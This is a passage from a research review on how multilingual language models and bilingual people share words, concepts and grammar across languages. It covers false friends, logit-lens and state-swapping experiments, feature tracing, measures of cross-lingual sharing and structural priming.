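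They used an existing multilingual model, XLM-R, to sort the shared tokens by meaning. They averaged its internal representations of each token over 100 occurrences in each language and compared the two averages. One vocabulary shared only the more similar half of the tokens, and another shared only the less similar half. Of the remaining two vocabularies, one shared all identical tokens and the other shared none, not even punctuation.

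They then trained the models further on a task in English and tested them on the same task in the other language. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the other language.

| Language paired with English | All tokens shared | More similar half shared | Less similar half shared | None shared |
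|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Sharing any tokens between languages was better than sharing none. For Spanish and German, it hardly mattered on this task whether the model shared the half of the tokens with similar meanings or the other half. For the other languages, sharing tokens with similar meanings helped more, even though they made up only about a tenth to a fifth of the running text. Results were broadly similar on a question-answering task, which did not include Swahili.

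The title claims somewhat more than the experiment shows. The "less similar" tokens are the bottom half of a ranking, and they make up 67% of the running text in Spanish and 77% in English. Most of them cannot be false friends like "brand", so the experiment does not isolate the effect of such words. Removing shared tokens also does not always have such drastic results. Kallini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which overlap made only a small difference to BERT-type models, which predict missing words from the text on both sides.

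Sharing tokens also distorted the models' representations. When English shared only the half of the overlapping tokens that were less similar in meaning with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili, the models represented those tokens as more alike across the two languages than tokens that do have similar meanings. As in the Dutch-English models, sharing a vocabulary entry brought the representations of a word's two uses closer, even when their meanings differed.

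These results are compatible with the human ones. A false friend can briefly slow a bilingual reader without preventing them from understanding the text. Kallini and colleagues measured how much of a skill learned in English carries over to another language, and a few misleading words may reduce that transfer only slightly.

### Asking larger models what the words mean

Larger models can answer questions about words directly. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) tested BLOOMZ, Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, all with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on English paired with Spanish, French and German. The first task showed the model eight solved examples, then asked whether two words had the same meaning.

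Mistral judged 99% of cognates correctly, 65% of translations with unrelated spellings and 37% of false friends. Llama 3.1 scored 94%, 72% and 29%. Both did worse on false friends than the 50% expected from guessing. When the two spellings were identical, as with English and German "gift", Mistral and the three Llama models judged every cognate correctly but at most 9% of the false friends, so they were evidently relying largely on spelling. BLOOMZ called nearly every pair different, which gave it 90% on false friends but only 22% on cognates.

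In the second task, the model chose between two definitions of one word. For false friends, the wrong option was the meaning of the lookalike in the other language. For example, Spanish *embarazada* means "pregnant", and the alternative described embarrassment. Llama 3.1 scored highest, at 65% overall. Averaged over the four languages, it scored 66% for cognates, 67% for unrelated translations and 63% for false friends, so cognates had no clear advantage. Llama 2 chose the correct definition of English words only about 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it had trouble with the format and that some of the errors may have little to do with meaning.

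Tanwar and colleagues then tested whether sentence context would help, but only with Llama 3.1, because people had to interpret its answers. They put a false friend from one language into a sentence written for its lookalike in the other. In "She bought a colorful 'balón' for her child", for example, the Spanish word for "ball" replaces "balloon". The model adopted the meaning the sentence called for, or otherwise resolved the mismatch, in about 70% of cases when a Spanish, French or German word appeared in an English sentence, but in only 34% when an English word appeared in a sentence in one of those languages.

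Context therefore helped mainly when it was in English. The scoring is debatable, though, because a child can be given a colourful ball, so the Spanish meaning of *balón* is not clearly wrong in that sentence.

Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Thank You, Stingray*, had already tested false friends in sentences, using four language pairs. The title plays on *pagi*, which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog. Models had to pick which of two sentences made more sense, or identify whether a sentence used a particular word correctly. Several of the larger models scored above 90% on the combined measure for cognates, but most scored close to chance on false friends. Scores were somewhat higher for the English and German pair than for the others.

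*Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) says these results show that models often choose the meaning from the language with more training data. An example is choosing the English meaning of "Angel", which means "fishing rod" in German. The original scores only partly support this. On false friends, the models showed little bias towards either language, because most did about equally badly in both.

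### Newer models, and two different alphabets

False friends are still harder for newer models. *When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, June 2026) presents a test of 1,858 pairs of Arabic and Hebrew words. One pair of false friends is Arabic *laḥm*, "meat", and the related Hebrew *leḥem*, "bread". In one task, the model classified each pair as cognates, false friends or loan words from a third language. In the other, it read an Arabic and a Hebrew sentence and judged whether one or both made sense. For false friends, one of the sentences misused the word. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time in both tasks.

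| Model | Classifying cognates (%) | Classifying false friends (%) | Judging cognate sentences (%) | Judging false-friend sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9 | 47.0 | 88.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.3 | 47.8 | 91.5 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84.0 | 38.7 | 90.7 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 91.6 | 1.1 | 17.0 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 71.4 | 94.6 | 35.6 |

A single column of results can be misleading, as it was for BLOOMZ. DeepSeek-v4-pro classified almost no pairs as false friends. GPT-4o was better at classifying false friends than cognates, but much worse at noticing when a sentence misused a false friend. The categories are also not always clear-cut. When a second linguist checked a sample of the cognates and false friends, the two annotators agreed on 85% of them.

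Example sentences improved classification for most of the stronger models. GPT-5.4 gained 10 percentage points across all three kinds of word, reaching 92%, and Gemma-4-31B gained 12.5. But in the second task, which always included sentences, the best model still missed more than 40% of the misused false friends. Gemma's most common mistake was to accept both sentences.

Shared embeddings cannot easily explain these errors, because Arabic and Hebrew use different alphabets, so the similar words have no letter tokens in common. The models must have learned the resemblance in some other way. When Liang and colleagues wrote both words in each pair in Latin letters, which makes the resemblance visible in the spelling, GPT-5.4's accuracy in classifying the pairs fell by 20 points.

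## Whether models represent meaning in a form shared by their languages

Multilingual BERT provided early evidence that models can connect languages without relying on shared tokens. Google trained it to predict missing words in Wikipedia text from 104 languages, without any translations. In 2019 Pires, Schlinger and Garrette trained it further on tasks in one language and found that it could then do them in others, including some with a different script. In 2020 Karthikeyan K and colleagues trained two-language versions of BERT in which they replaced every character of the English text with an unrelated symbol, so that the two languages had no tokens in common. Transfer fell only slightly. Kallini and colleagues later measured much larger drops in transfer in models that predict the next word.

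Such results suggest a shared representation, an internal state or component that a model uses for the same content in more than one language. But they are based only on the model's output, so more recent methods examine the layers between input and output.

### Reading the middle layers as words

A model normally converts only its final layer's numbers into word probabilities. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The input is the model's state for the last token of a prompt, meaning the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

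probabilities = softmax(W × state)

W has one row of numbers per token. Multiplying W by the state gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, a model family whose training text was about 89% English. Their prompts were in other languages and had only one correct next token. One asked for the Chinese translation of French *fleur* ("flower"), 花. In the first half of the layers, the lens produced no suitable word. Then the English word "flower" suddenly became likely, although the task didn't call for English. The Chinese character overtook it only near the last layer.

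*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes this as a pivot, with the model translating French into English before Chinese. Wendler and colleagues make the weaker proposal that the middle layers represent concepts in a space of their own, which lies closer to English than to the other languages. A state that represented the concept of a flower independently of any language would still produce "flower" under the lens if the English word's row in W matched it best.

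Which language lies closest seems to depend on the training text. According to the Aya-23 study, two models trained heavily on Japanese, LLM-jp and Swallow (a version of Llama-2 with further training on Japanese), default to their dominant training language instead of English. However, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) cites work by Alabi and colleagues in which adapted models continued to form their predictions in the original model's main language until the final layers. It is therefore unclear how far later training can change the pattern.

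The choice of method also affects the answer. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared several ways of identifying the language of the same internal states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. In translation tasks that did not involve English, the lens often showed fairly high probabilities for English answers in Llama-2. The probabilities were lower in Aya-23, which was trained to be multilingual, and lower still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

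On open-ended exam questions, the methods gave different results. The ordinary lens pointed to English much more than it had in the translation tasks. A "tuned" lens, which uses a learned correction to map each layer's states onto final-layer states, pointed mostly to the language of the prompt. So did a method that clusters the states from texts in each language and checks which cluster a new state resembles, without producing any words.

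Each method may be biased. The ordinary lens uses a conversion fitted only to the final layer. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final state, so it may detect the output language before the model has settled on it. Bayazit and colleagues conclude they cannot tell which method is right, because nobody can observe the "true" internal language directly.

### Swapping states between translations

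The lens shows what a researcher can extract from a state, which may differ from what the model uses. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested what the model uses by changing the states. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 two prompts, each with five solved translations followed by a new word to translate. In one prompt, the new word was German for "book", to be translated into Italian. In the other, it was French for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese. At one layer, they copied the state of the last token in the "book" prompt into the same position in the "lemon" prompt, then let the model finish.

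| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer to the "lemon" prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian (*limone*) |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian (*libro*) |

This pattern, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, suggests that the model determines the output language before it retrieves the word's meaning. In layers 12 to 16, the copied state specifies Italian as the output language but does not yet contain the meaning "book".

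Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might represent the concept separately from the language and combine the two at the end. Or it might represent "the German word for book" as an inseparable whole and have a different translation procedure for every pair of languages. To find out, they took the states of the word itself from five prompts, in which it appeared in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They averaged these states and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each state is the sum of a concept and a language, averaging preserves the concept:

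average state = concept + average of the five language parts

If the two are inseparable, the average should be a mixture that no translation procedure can use. But the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability with the averaged state than with a state from a single language. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages didn't help in this way, so the improvement did not come just from using more prompts. The improvement also appeared in five other models, including Llama 3 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. From averaged states, the models could also write definitions about as good as those they wrote when asked directly.

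The experiment is good evidence against a separate procedure for each language pair, but weaker evidence against an English pivot. If the model had converted all five words into something like English "book", it could also have used their average easily. Dumas and colleagues note that they tested only very simple concepts, not ones tied to a particular language, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

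### Tracing "the opposite of small"

Feature tracing aims to follow the steps of a model's computation. A single number in a model's state rarely has a clear meaning, because it contributes to many unrelated calculations. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the states as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. They can test the resulting diagram of the computation by suppressing or strengthening features.

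In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated a concept of largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt, and both sets together led to an answer in that language, such as *grand* in French.

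The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the oppositeness features with synonym features from an English prompt, the French and Chinese answers became synonyms of "small" in those languages. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, the model gave the opposite of "hot". Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. But the synonym features worked only at several times their normal strength, which suggests that the diagram leaves out part of the process. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

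To see how general this sharing is, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations:

proportion shared = features active in both ÷ features active in either

If a paragraph activates ten features in English and eight in French, with six in common, the shared proportion is six of twelve distinct features, or 0.5. Unrelated paragraphs provided a baseline. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet.

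Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report in *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal research notes, that the proportion of shared features is also higher for longer passages. A longer passage gives unrelated features more chances to become active, which could explain the result. But when they compared single sentences from English and French versions of the same paragraphs, the last sentences generally shared more than the first, whereas with unrelated paragraphs the last sentences shared less. The model's states for the two languages therefore seem to become more alike as the context makes the meaning clearer.

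Even in this model, English had an advantage. The features for largeness were often more strongly connected to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages, which relied more on language-specific features.

### Changing the share of English

Claude's training mix was fixed before anyone traced its features. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models so that they could vary the amount of English in the training data. Their study, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, first appeared in November 2025.

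Harrasse and colleagues trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four models used the 12-layer GPT-2 design, with about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text that was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English. The other four languages split the rest equally, so each made up 2.5% of the text in the 90% English mixture and 20% in the 20% English mixture. Another 12-layer model was trained on equal amounts of the four other languages and no English. The researchers also trained four smaller, four-layer models on simple stories, and examined an existing 1-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2. They built their tokenizer from equal amounts of text in all five languages so that the vocabulary would not cause differences between the mixtures.

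They scored each feature by how evenly the five languages activated it:

multilingual score = −Σ p(l) log p(l) ÷ log 5

Here p(l) is the proportion of the feature's activating text samples that are in language l. A feature that activates only on French text scores 0. One that activates equally on French and German, and on no other language, scores log 2 ÷ log 5, or about 0.43. One that activates equally on all five languages scores 1. For their main results, Harrasse and colleagues used the 100 samples that activated each feature most strongly. When averaging the scores in a layer, they gave more weight to features that were active more often.

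In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model without English showed the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 showed a similar pattern, but in the four-layer models the score was about the same in every layer.

A high score shows that several languages activate a feature, but not that the feature represents the same meaning in each. The diagrams of individual computations provide more direct evidence. When the 20% English model completed "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" in each of the five languages, it used shared groups of features in the middle layers. It relied more on language-specific features for prepositions, although *The Same but Different* found evidence of shared circuits for some grammatical processes in English and Chinese.

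Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle layers an architectural property rather than a result of English dominance. The model trained without English is evidence that English dominance is not the cause. But they did not compare architectures in any detail, and the one change they made, using fewer layers, removed the pattern. Their results fit the narrower conclusion that a 12-layer model of this kind learns shared features from any of these language mixtures.

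The late layers contained a small number of language features, each active on between half and nearly all of the tokens in its language. English had fewer of these features than the other languages, which Harrasse and colleagues interpret as a sign that it is the default. The features' activity could be calculated largely from the input tokens and the features of early layers, so information about the language was available throughout the model. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off one language's late features and added another's, words in the new language rose in the model's ranking of possible answers, but getting exactly the right word usually required further changes. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* also distinguishes a process that maintains the output language from one that represents meaning.

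Shared representations did not make the models equally good in every language. The model trained on 90% English failed when asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men". In Arabic, it lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages. The group appeared in Arabic once the English share fell to 50%, and adding it artificially produced the correct answer. The tokenizer also put Arabic at a disadvantage, despite its balanced design. It split the average Arabic word into 1.97 tokens, compared with 1.53 for English, and 89% of the Arabic fragments had no meaning of their own. The early layers therefore had to reassemble words before later layers could use their meaning.

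Harrasse and colleagues report that between 77% and 84% of the features specific to other languages also belong to English, depending on the training mix. These figures are hard to use because they conflict with the study's own definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the samples that activate it are in that language. Under that definition, a feature could belong to two languages only if exactly half its samples came from each, which cannot be true of so many features. The figures must therefore measure something other than what the definition describes.

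### English pivot, neutral space or mixture

Researchers interpret these findings in three main ways, each of which leads to different predictions. If models translate everything into English internally, English should appear as an intermediate step when they translate between French and Chinese, as it did in Llama-2. A model trained without English should then either use another language for this step or lack shared middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues' model without English still developed shared middle layers, even though its training data had no dominant language to replace English. Models therefore do not need English to develop shared middle layers, though a model trained mostly on English may still use English in them.

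If the middle layers are neutral between languages, averaging states from different languages should preserve the meaning, and no language should be favored there. Averaging did preserve the meaning. But the strong English signal in Llama-2 and the stronger connections to English words in Claude are evidence against complete neutrality, unless the English signal arises only when the model, or the lens, converts a state into words.

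In the mixed interpretation, models share many features across languages, keep information about the language alongside them, and favour the language most common in their training data. This fits nearly all the results, partly because it predicts less. To test it properly, researchers would have to specify how much a model shares and how this should change with training, which requires a reliable measure of sharing.

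### Four measures that disagree

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four measures on 21 models from five families. They used 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages. All four measures run from 0 to 1, with higher values meant to indicate more sharing:

- **Overall geometry (CKA)** compares the pattern of distances between sentences in one language with the pattern in another.
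- **Neuron correlation (ANC)** tests whether each individual number in the state rises and falls with the same sentences in both languages.
- **Foreign clusters (λ)** is the proportion of tokens whose states fit another language's cluster better than their own.
- **Neighbourhood overlap (ILO)** finds the five most similar states to each token's state and checks how often, and how widely, they come from other languages.

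They also trained each model on five tasks in English and tested it in other languages. The transfer score is its average accuracy there.

| Model | CKA | ANC | λ | ILO | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
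| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The disagreement is clearest for XGLM. It is a multilingual model that transfers well, but it scores the same on the cluster measure as OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English.

Holmström and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's states to point in similar directions whatever the text means. In the layers with the most sharing, even randomly chosen states had an average cosine similarity between 0.86 and 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The cluster measure first discards the directions in which states vary least. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, this left only two dimensions out of a thousand or more.

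They then trained a simple classifier to identify the language from a state. In layers with high cluster scores, it did no better than guessing with only the two remaining dimensions, but was 96–99% accurate with the discarded ones. The measure had indicated mixing because it had removed the information that distinguished the languages. A strictly neutral space is therefore unlikely in these models, because a classifier can still identify the language from the states in those layers. The models could still represent concepts in a common form, as in the sum that Dumas and colleagues proposed.

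Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.90 for neighbourhood overlap, 0.84 for neuron correlation, 0.52 for foreign clusters and 0.14 for overall geometry. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by the measure gave exactly the same order as ranking them by transfer. The first two correlations held after adjustment for model size and on each of the five tasks separately. But when Holmström and colleagues compared models within the same family, only neighbourhood overlap had a statistically significant relationship to transfer (p = 0.014, compared with 0.40 for neuron correlation).

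They recommend neighbourhood overlap but do not consider it a validated measure of sharing. Five families are a small sample, and more varied training data could improve both sharing and transfer without one causing the other. Even a model that transfers better may not have every fact available in every language. Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Bridging the Language Gap* that a model can answer a question in English and fail the same question in another language.

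Anisotropy affects the debate about English too. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that, in the reasoning model R1-Qwen-32B, the states for widely used languages were more similar to English than those for less common ones. The paper interprets this as convergence towards an English-centred way of reasoning. But if nearly all of the model's states are similar, small differences in cosine similarity are hard to interpret. A comparison with English alone also cannot show whether French and Chinese are as close to each other as they are to English. Similar caution applies to the cluster method that Bayazit and colleagues used, because it comes from the same earlier work as the measure that did badly on XGLM.

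### One conceptual store in people

Psychologists debated a similar question about bilinguals long before multilingual language models existed. In Kroll and Stewart's 1994 revised hierarchical model, bilinguals have one store of concepts and a separate store of words for each language. First-language words connect strongly to concepts. Second-language words at first depend on their first-language translations, then develop stronger links to concepts as the learner becomes proficient.

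The model predicts that people translate faster into their first language, because they can go directly from word to word. Translating into the second language should require them to go through the meaning. To test this, Kroll and Stewart asked Dutch-English bilinguals to translate lists of words that were either grouped by category or mixed. Grouping the words slowed translation into English, presumably because related meanings competed, but did not slow translation into Dutch.

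In 2010 Brysbaert and Duyck argued that psychologists should abandon the hierarchical model. They saw little evidence for separate word stores, since words from both languages compete during reading, and thought that second-language words connect to meanings more strongly than the model allows. Kroll and colleagues replied that two languages can be active together without being stored together. In Goertz's translation experiment, participants translated control words about equally fast in both directions, although the model predicts a difference in speed. This result is consistent with the model if the participants knew English well, because the difference should shrink with proficiency.

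The dispute is mainly about words and the links between them, rather than whether the two languages share concepts at all. Some researchers think the sharing is only partial. Annette de Groot proposes that a word's meaning consists of many smaller features, and that translations share more of these features when they refer to concrete things than when they are abstract. Her account would therefore predict the most overlap in people for the simple concepts that Dumas and colleagues tested.

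A model's pivot through English resembles a learner's route through the first language, but English was the most common language in Llama-2's training, not an earlier one. The English signal also appeared when Llama-2 translated from French into Chinese, whereas the hierarchical model concerns a learner's first language and one other. The signal is weaker in more multilingual models, which resembles the effect of proficiency, but this finding comes from comparing different models rather than following one as it learns. When Bayazit and colleagues followed OLMo-2, a mainly English model, through training, the lens gradually became more likely to indicate with high confidence a language other than the prompt's. A learner who was coming to depend less on the first language should show the opposite trend.

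For German-English bilinguals, "court" led to "meal" through German *Gericht*, which means both. This suggests a stricter test of the pivot through English. French *rive* (the side of a river) and *banque* (the financial institution) are unrelated, but English uses "bank" for both. If a mainly English model passes through the English word itself, reading *rive* in a French sentence should make French words about money slightly more likely. If it passes through a concept that only lies close to English, *rive* should have no such effect.

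## Whether grammar is shared between languages

Bilinguals could share concepts between their languages and still have a separate grammar for each. Spanish and English form passives in much the same way, but a speaker might have learned the two constructions independently. Psychologists test this with structural priming, people's tendency to reuse or expect a sentence structure they have just encountered. After hearing "The grandmother is being tickled by the girl", for example, people are more likely to use a passive in their next sentence. If a passive in one language makes passives more likely in the other, the two constructions must be connected in some way.

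### Priming between languages in people

*Is Syntax Separate or Shared Between Languages?* (Hartsuiker, Pickering and Veltkamp, 2004) tested 24 Spanish-English bilinguals in a game where they described cards to each other. A participant might hear *El camión es perseguido por el taxi* ("The truck is chased by the taxi") and then have to describe a different card in English. They used English passives considerably more often after a Spanish passive than after other Spanish sentences.

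Hartsuiker and colleagues proposed that bilinguals use a single representation of the passive for both languages. In their account, the verbs "chase" and *perseguir* both connect to this representation and to one concept of chasing. Hearing the Spanish sentence activates the passive, and enough activation remains to influence the next English sentence. Garcia, Roeser and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing apart the impact of different forms of overlap*, mention a more cautious interpretation, in which each language has its own passive and the two are directly linked.

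The connection seems to grow stronger with proficiency. In 2013 Sarah Bernolet and colleagues tested Dutch speakers who had learned English late. Dutch has two possessives that resemble the English ones, *het hemd van de jongen* ("the shirt of the boy") and *de jongen zijn hemd* (literally "the boy his shirt"). The better the participants knew English, the more the Dutch construction influenced which English possessive they chose.

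In a second experiment, both sentences were in English. Less proficient speakers showed much weaker priming when the object changed, for example from a thumb to a shirt, than when it stayed the same. They may have learned the English possessive with particular nouns before generalising it. *Syntactic representations in late learners of a second language* describes a model of this development, in which second-language structures become more abstract and more integrated with those of the first language. The 2013 results fit this model, although the study compared people at different levels of proficiency rather than following the same learners over time.

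The effect also occurs in reading. In *Syntactic priming in German–English bilinguals during sentence comprehension*, participants read English sentences faster after a sentence with the same structure, whether that earlier sentence was English or German. Declerck, Wen and colleagues found further evidence without using primes. In *Unified syntax in the bilingual mind*, they showed French-English bilinguals four words for a fifth of a second and asked them to report one. The participants did better with "ses feet sont big" ("his feet are big") than with the scrambled "sont feet ses big", although the first is grammatical only if the reader combines the two languages.

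### Measuring priming in a language model

Researchers can give a model the same prime sentences and calculate the probability of each target sentence that might follow. Dutch and English both have two ways to describe giving or showing something to someone. One uses a preposition, as in *De kok toont een hoed aan de bokser* ("The cook shows a hat to the boxer"). The other puts the two objects side by side, as in *De kok toont de bokser een hoed* ("The cook shows the boxer a hat"). After each Dutch prime, the researchers compare the probabilities of two English targets, "The chef gives a hat to the swimmer" and "The chef gives the swimmer a hat".

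The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is extremely small. To make the numbers comparable, researchers calculate the prepositional target's share of the two targets' combined probability:

share = P(prepositional target | prime) ÷ [P(prepositional target | prime) + P(double-object target | prime)]

priming effect = share after a prepositional prime − share after a double-object prime

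Suppose that after a prepositional Dutch prime, a model assigns a probability of 0.04 to the prepositional English target and 0.01 to the double-object target. The prepositional target's share is 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 0.80. After a double-object prime, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02, so the share is 0.60. The priming effect is the difference, 0.20. The prepositional target is more probable after either prime, but its share is larger when the Dutch prime has the same structure.

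These illustrative probabilities come from *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023), the first large test of priming between languages in transformers. The paper tested seven models from the XGLM and PolyLM families on sentences from eight human experiments that had all found priming.

| Prime and target language | Construction | Models with significant priming |
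|---|---|---|
| Dutch to English | Giving and showing | 6 of 7 |
| English to Dutch | Giving and showing | 7 of 7 |
| Dutch to English | Possessive | 7 of 7 |
| Spanish to English | Passive | 4 of 7 |
| Greek to English | Passive | 5 of 7 |
| Polish to English | Passive | 4 of 7 |
| German to English | Giving and showing | 1 of 7 |
| English to German | Giving and showing | 2 of 7 |

The two models that failed on Greek were the PolyLMs, which had no Greek in their intended training data. The German results are the clearest failures but also the least informative, because the German experiment had only 32 prime sentences, compared with 192 in each Dutch experiment, and its effect in people was small too. Its original authors noted that German uses the prepositional form more restrictively than English does.

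XGLM-4.5B, the only model deliberately trained on all the languages in the study, showed no significant priming from Polish to English. Three other XGLM models did, although their developers had not intended to include Polish. Michaelov and colleagues estimate that those models' training text contained at least 1.5 million Polish tokens, which might be enough to produce priming. This does not explain why XGLM-4.5B, which was trained on more Polish, showed no significant effect.

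Michaelov and colleagues checked only whether the effects went in the same direction in models as in people, because the sizes of the effects are hard to compare. The people in these experiments described pictures, which the models never saw. Agreement in direction alone is a weak match, but it holds across several constructions and language pairs.

They also swapped primes and targets to test directions for which they had no human data. Most models still showed priming from English to Dutch and Spanish, but only two did from English to Greek and only one from English to Polish. The models were trained on less Greek and Polish than Spanish, so either the amount of text or something about the languages could explain the difference.

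### When priming appears, and in which direction

*On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) controlled the amount of text by training 16 small models from scratch, each on English and either Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. The first half of training used only the first language, and the second half used either an even mixture of both languages or only the second. Every language pair was trained in both orders.

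The models showed no priming before training on the second language began. Priming then emerged quickly and was stable in the English-Dutch model after 600 training steps (4.9 million Dutch tokens), less than 1% of the way through the second half of training. In the model that learned Dutch first, priming into English appeared at the same time as a jump in its score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical English sentences to ungrammatical ones. This resembles the link between priming and proficiency in people.

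The group had found an even earlier effect in a previous Dutch-English model. *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports a significant increase in priming after 120 steps, when the model had been trained on 983,040 English tokens. But a small difference in the expected direction already appeared during the Dutch-only phase, possibly because the Dutch text contained some English. The model may therefore have been exposed to more English than the token count indicates.

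The asymmetry between directions remained when the amounts of text were equal. In the models trained on a mixture of languages, priming was significant in all five tests with English targets, but with English primes it was significant only for the Dutch sentences about giving and showing and for the Greek passives. Priming was stronger with English targets whether the model had learned English first or second.

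This suggests another explanation for the human results. Priming in people is generally stronger from the first language to the second, which researchers have attributed to the order in which people learn the languages. But the second language in these experiments is nearly always English. Arnett and colleagues suggest that English may be easier to prime because it relies heavily on word order, whereas Polish and Greek convey more through word endings. Testing native English speakers who are proficient in another language would separate the two explanations. Another possible explanation for the models' results is that some English slipped into the other languages' training text and gave English targets an advantage.

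Priming was also less robust between dissimilar languages. Models that read only the second language in the second half of training largely forgot the first. These models still showed priming in both directions between English and Dutch and between English and Spanish. With Polish, priming survived only from English to Polish, and with Greek it survived in neither direction. Greek, for example, has its own alphabet, marks subjects and objects with case endings, and changes the verb itself to form a passive (*klotsaei* means "kicks" and *klotsiete* means "is kicked"). Four languages are too few to determine which differences matter. Contrary to this pattern, the mixed-training models showed significant priming from English to Greek but not from English to Spanish.

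### Changing one language with a direction found in another

Priming shows that a Dutch sentence can influence an English one, but not which part of the model is responsible. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) looks for that part directly.

Their method starts with two sentences that differ in one grammatical property. "The man near the cabinet" should continue with "is", and "The men near the cabinet" with "are". The model's state at a given word and layer is a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each of its numbers. A training procedure searches for a single direction in that space that controls the choice between "is" and "are". It tests a candidate direction by changing the state of the original sentence:

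new state = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here *b* is the state for the original sentence, *s* is the state for the other sentence, and *a* is the direction, with a length of 1. The products s · a and b · a measure how far each state lies along *a*. If "the man" has a value of 1 and "the men" a value of 4, the formula moves the first state 3 units along the direction and leaves the rest of that state unchanged. If "are" then becomes more likely than "is", that one direction affects number agreement.

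Boguraev and colleagues then tested the direction they had found in English on two Italian phrases, *L'uomo vicino alla tavola* ("The man near the table") and *Gli uomini vicino alla tavola* ("The men near the table"). If the model handled number separately in Italian, moving the state along the English direction should not change the Italian verb from *è* ("is") to *sono* ("are").

They tested three constructions:

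- **Number agreement**, as in the example above.
- **Pronoun gender**, where "James lied because" should lead to "he" and "Mary lied because" to "she".
- **Questions inside sentences**, where "I know that she saw" still needs an object, but "I know what she saw" can end there because "what" is the object.

The study covered 15 languages, though not every language has all three contrasts. Chinese, for instance, has no grammatical number. The four models were mGPT, Tiny Aya and two sizes of Llama 3.2, ranging from 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

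In every model and construction, directions from one language worked significantly better in other languages than in two control conditions. One control kept the sentences but replaced the two possible answers with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run". A direction that merely disrupted the model or pushed it towards arbitrary words might have had an effect there too. The other control applied a direction from one construction to a different construction, to check that the direction was specific to number, for example, and didn't work for just any grammatical contrast.

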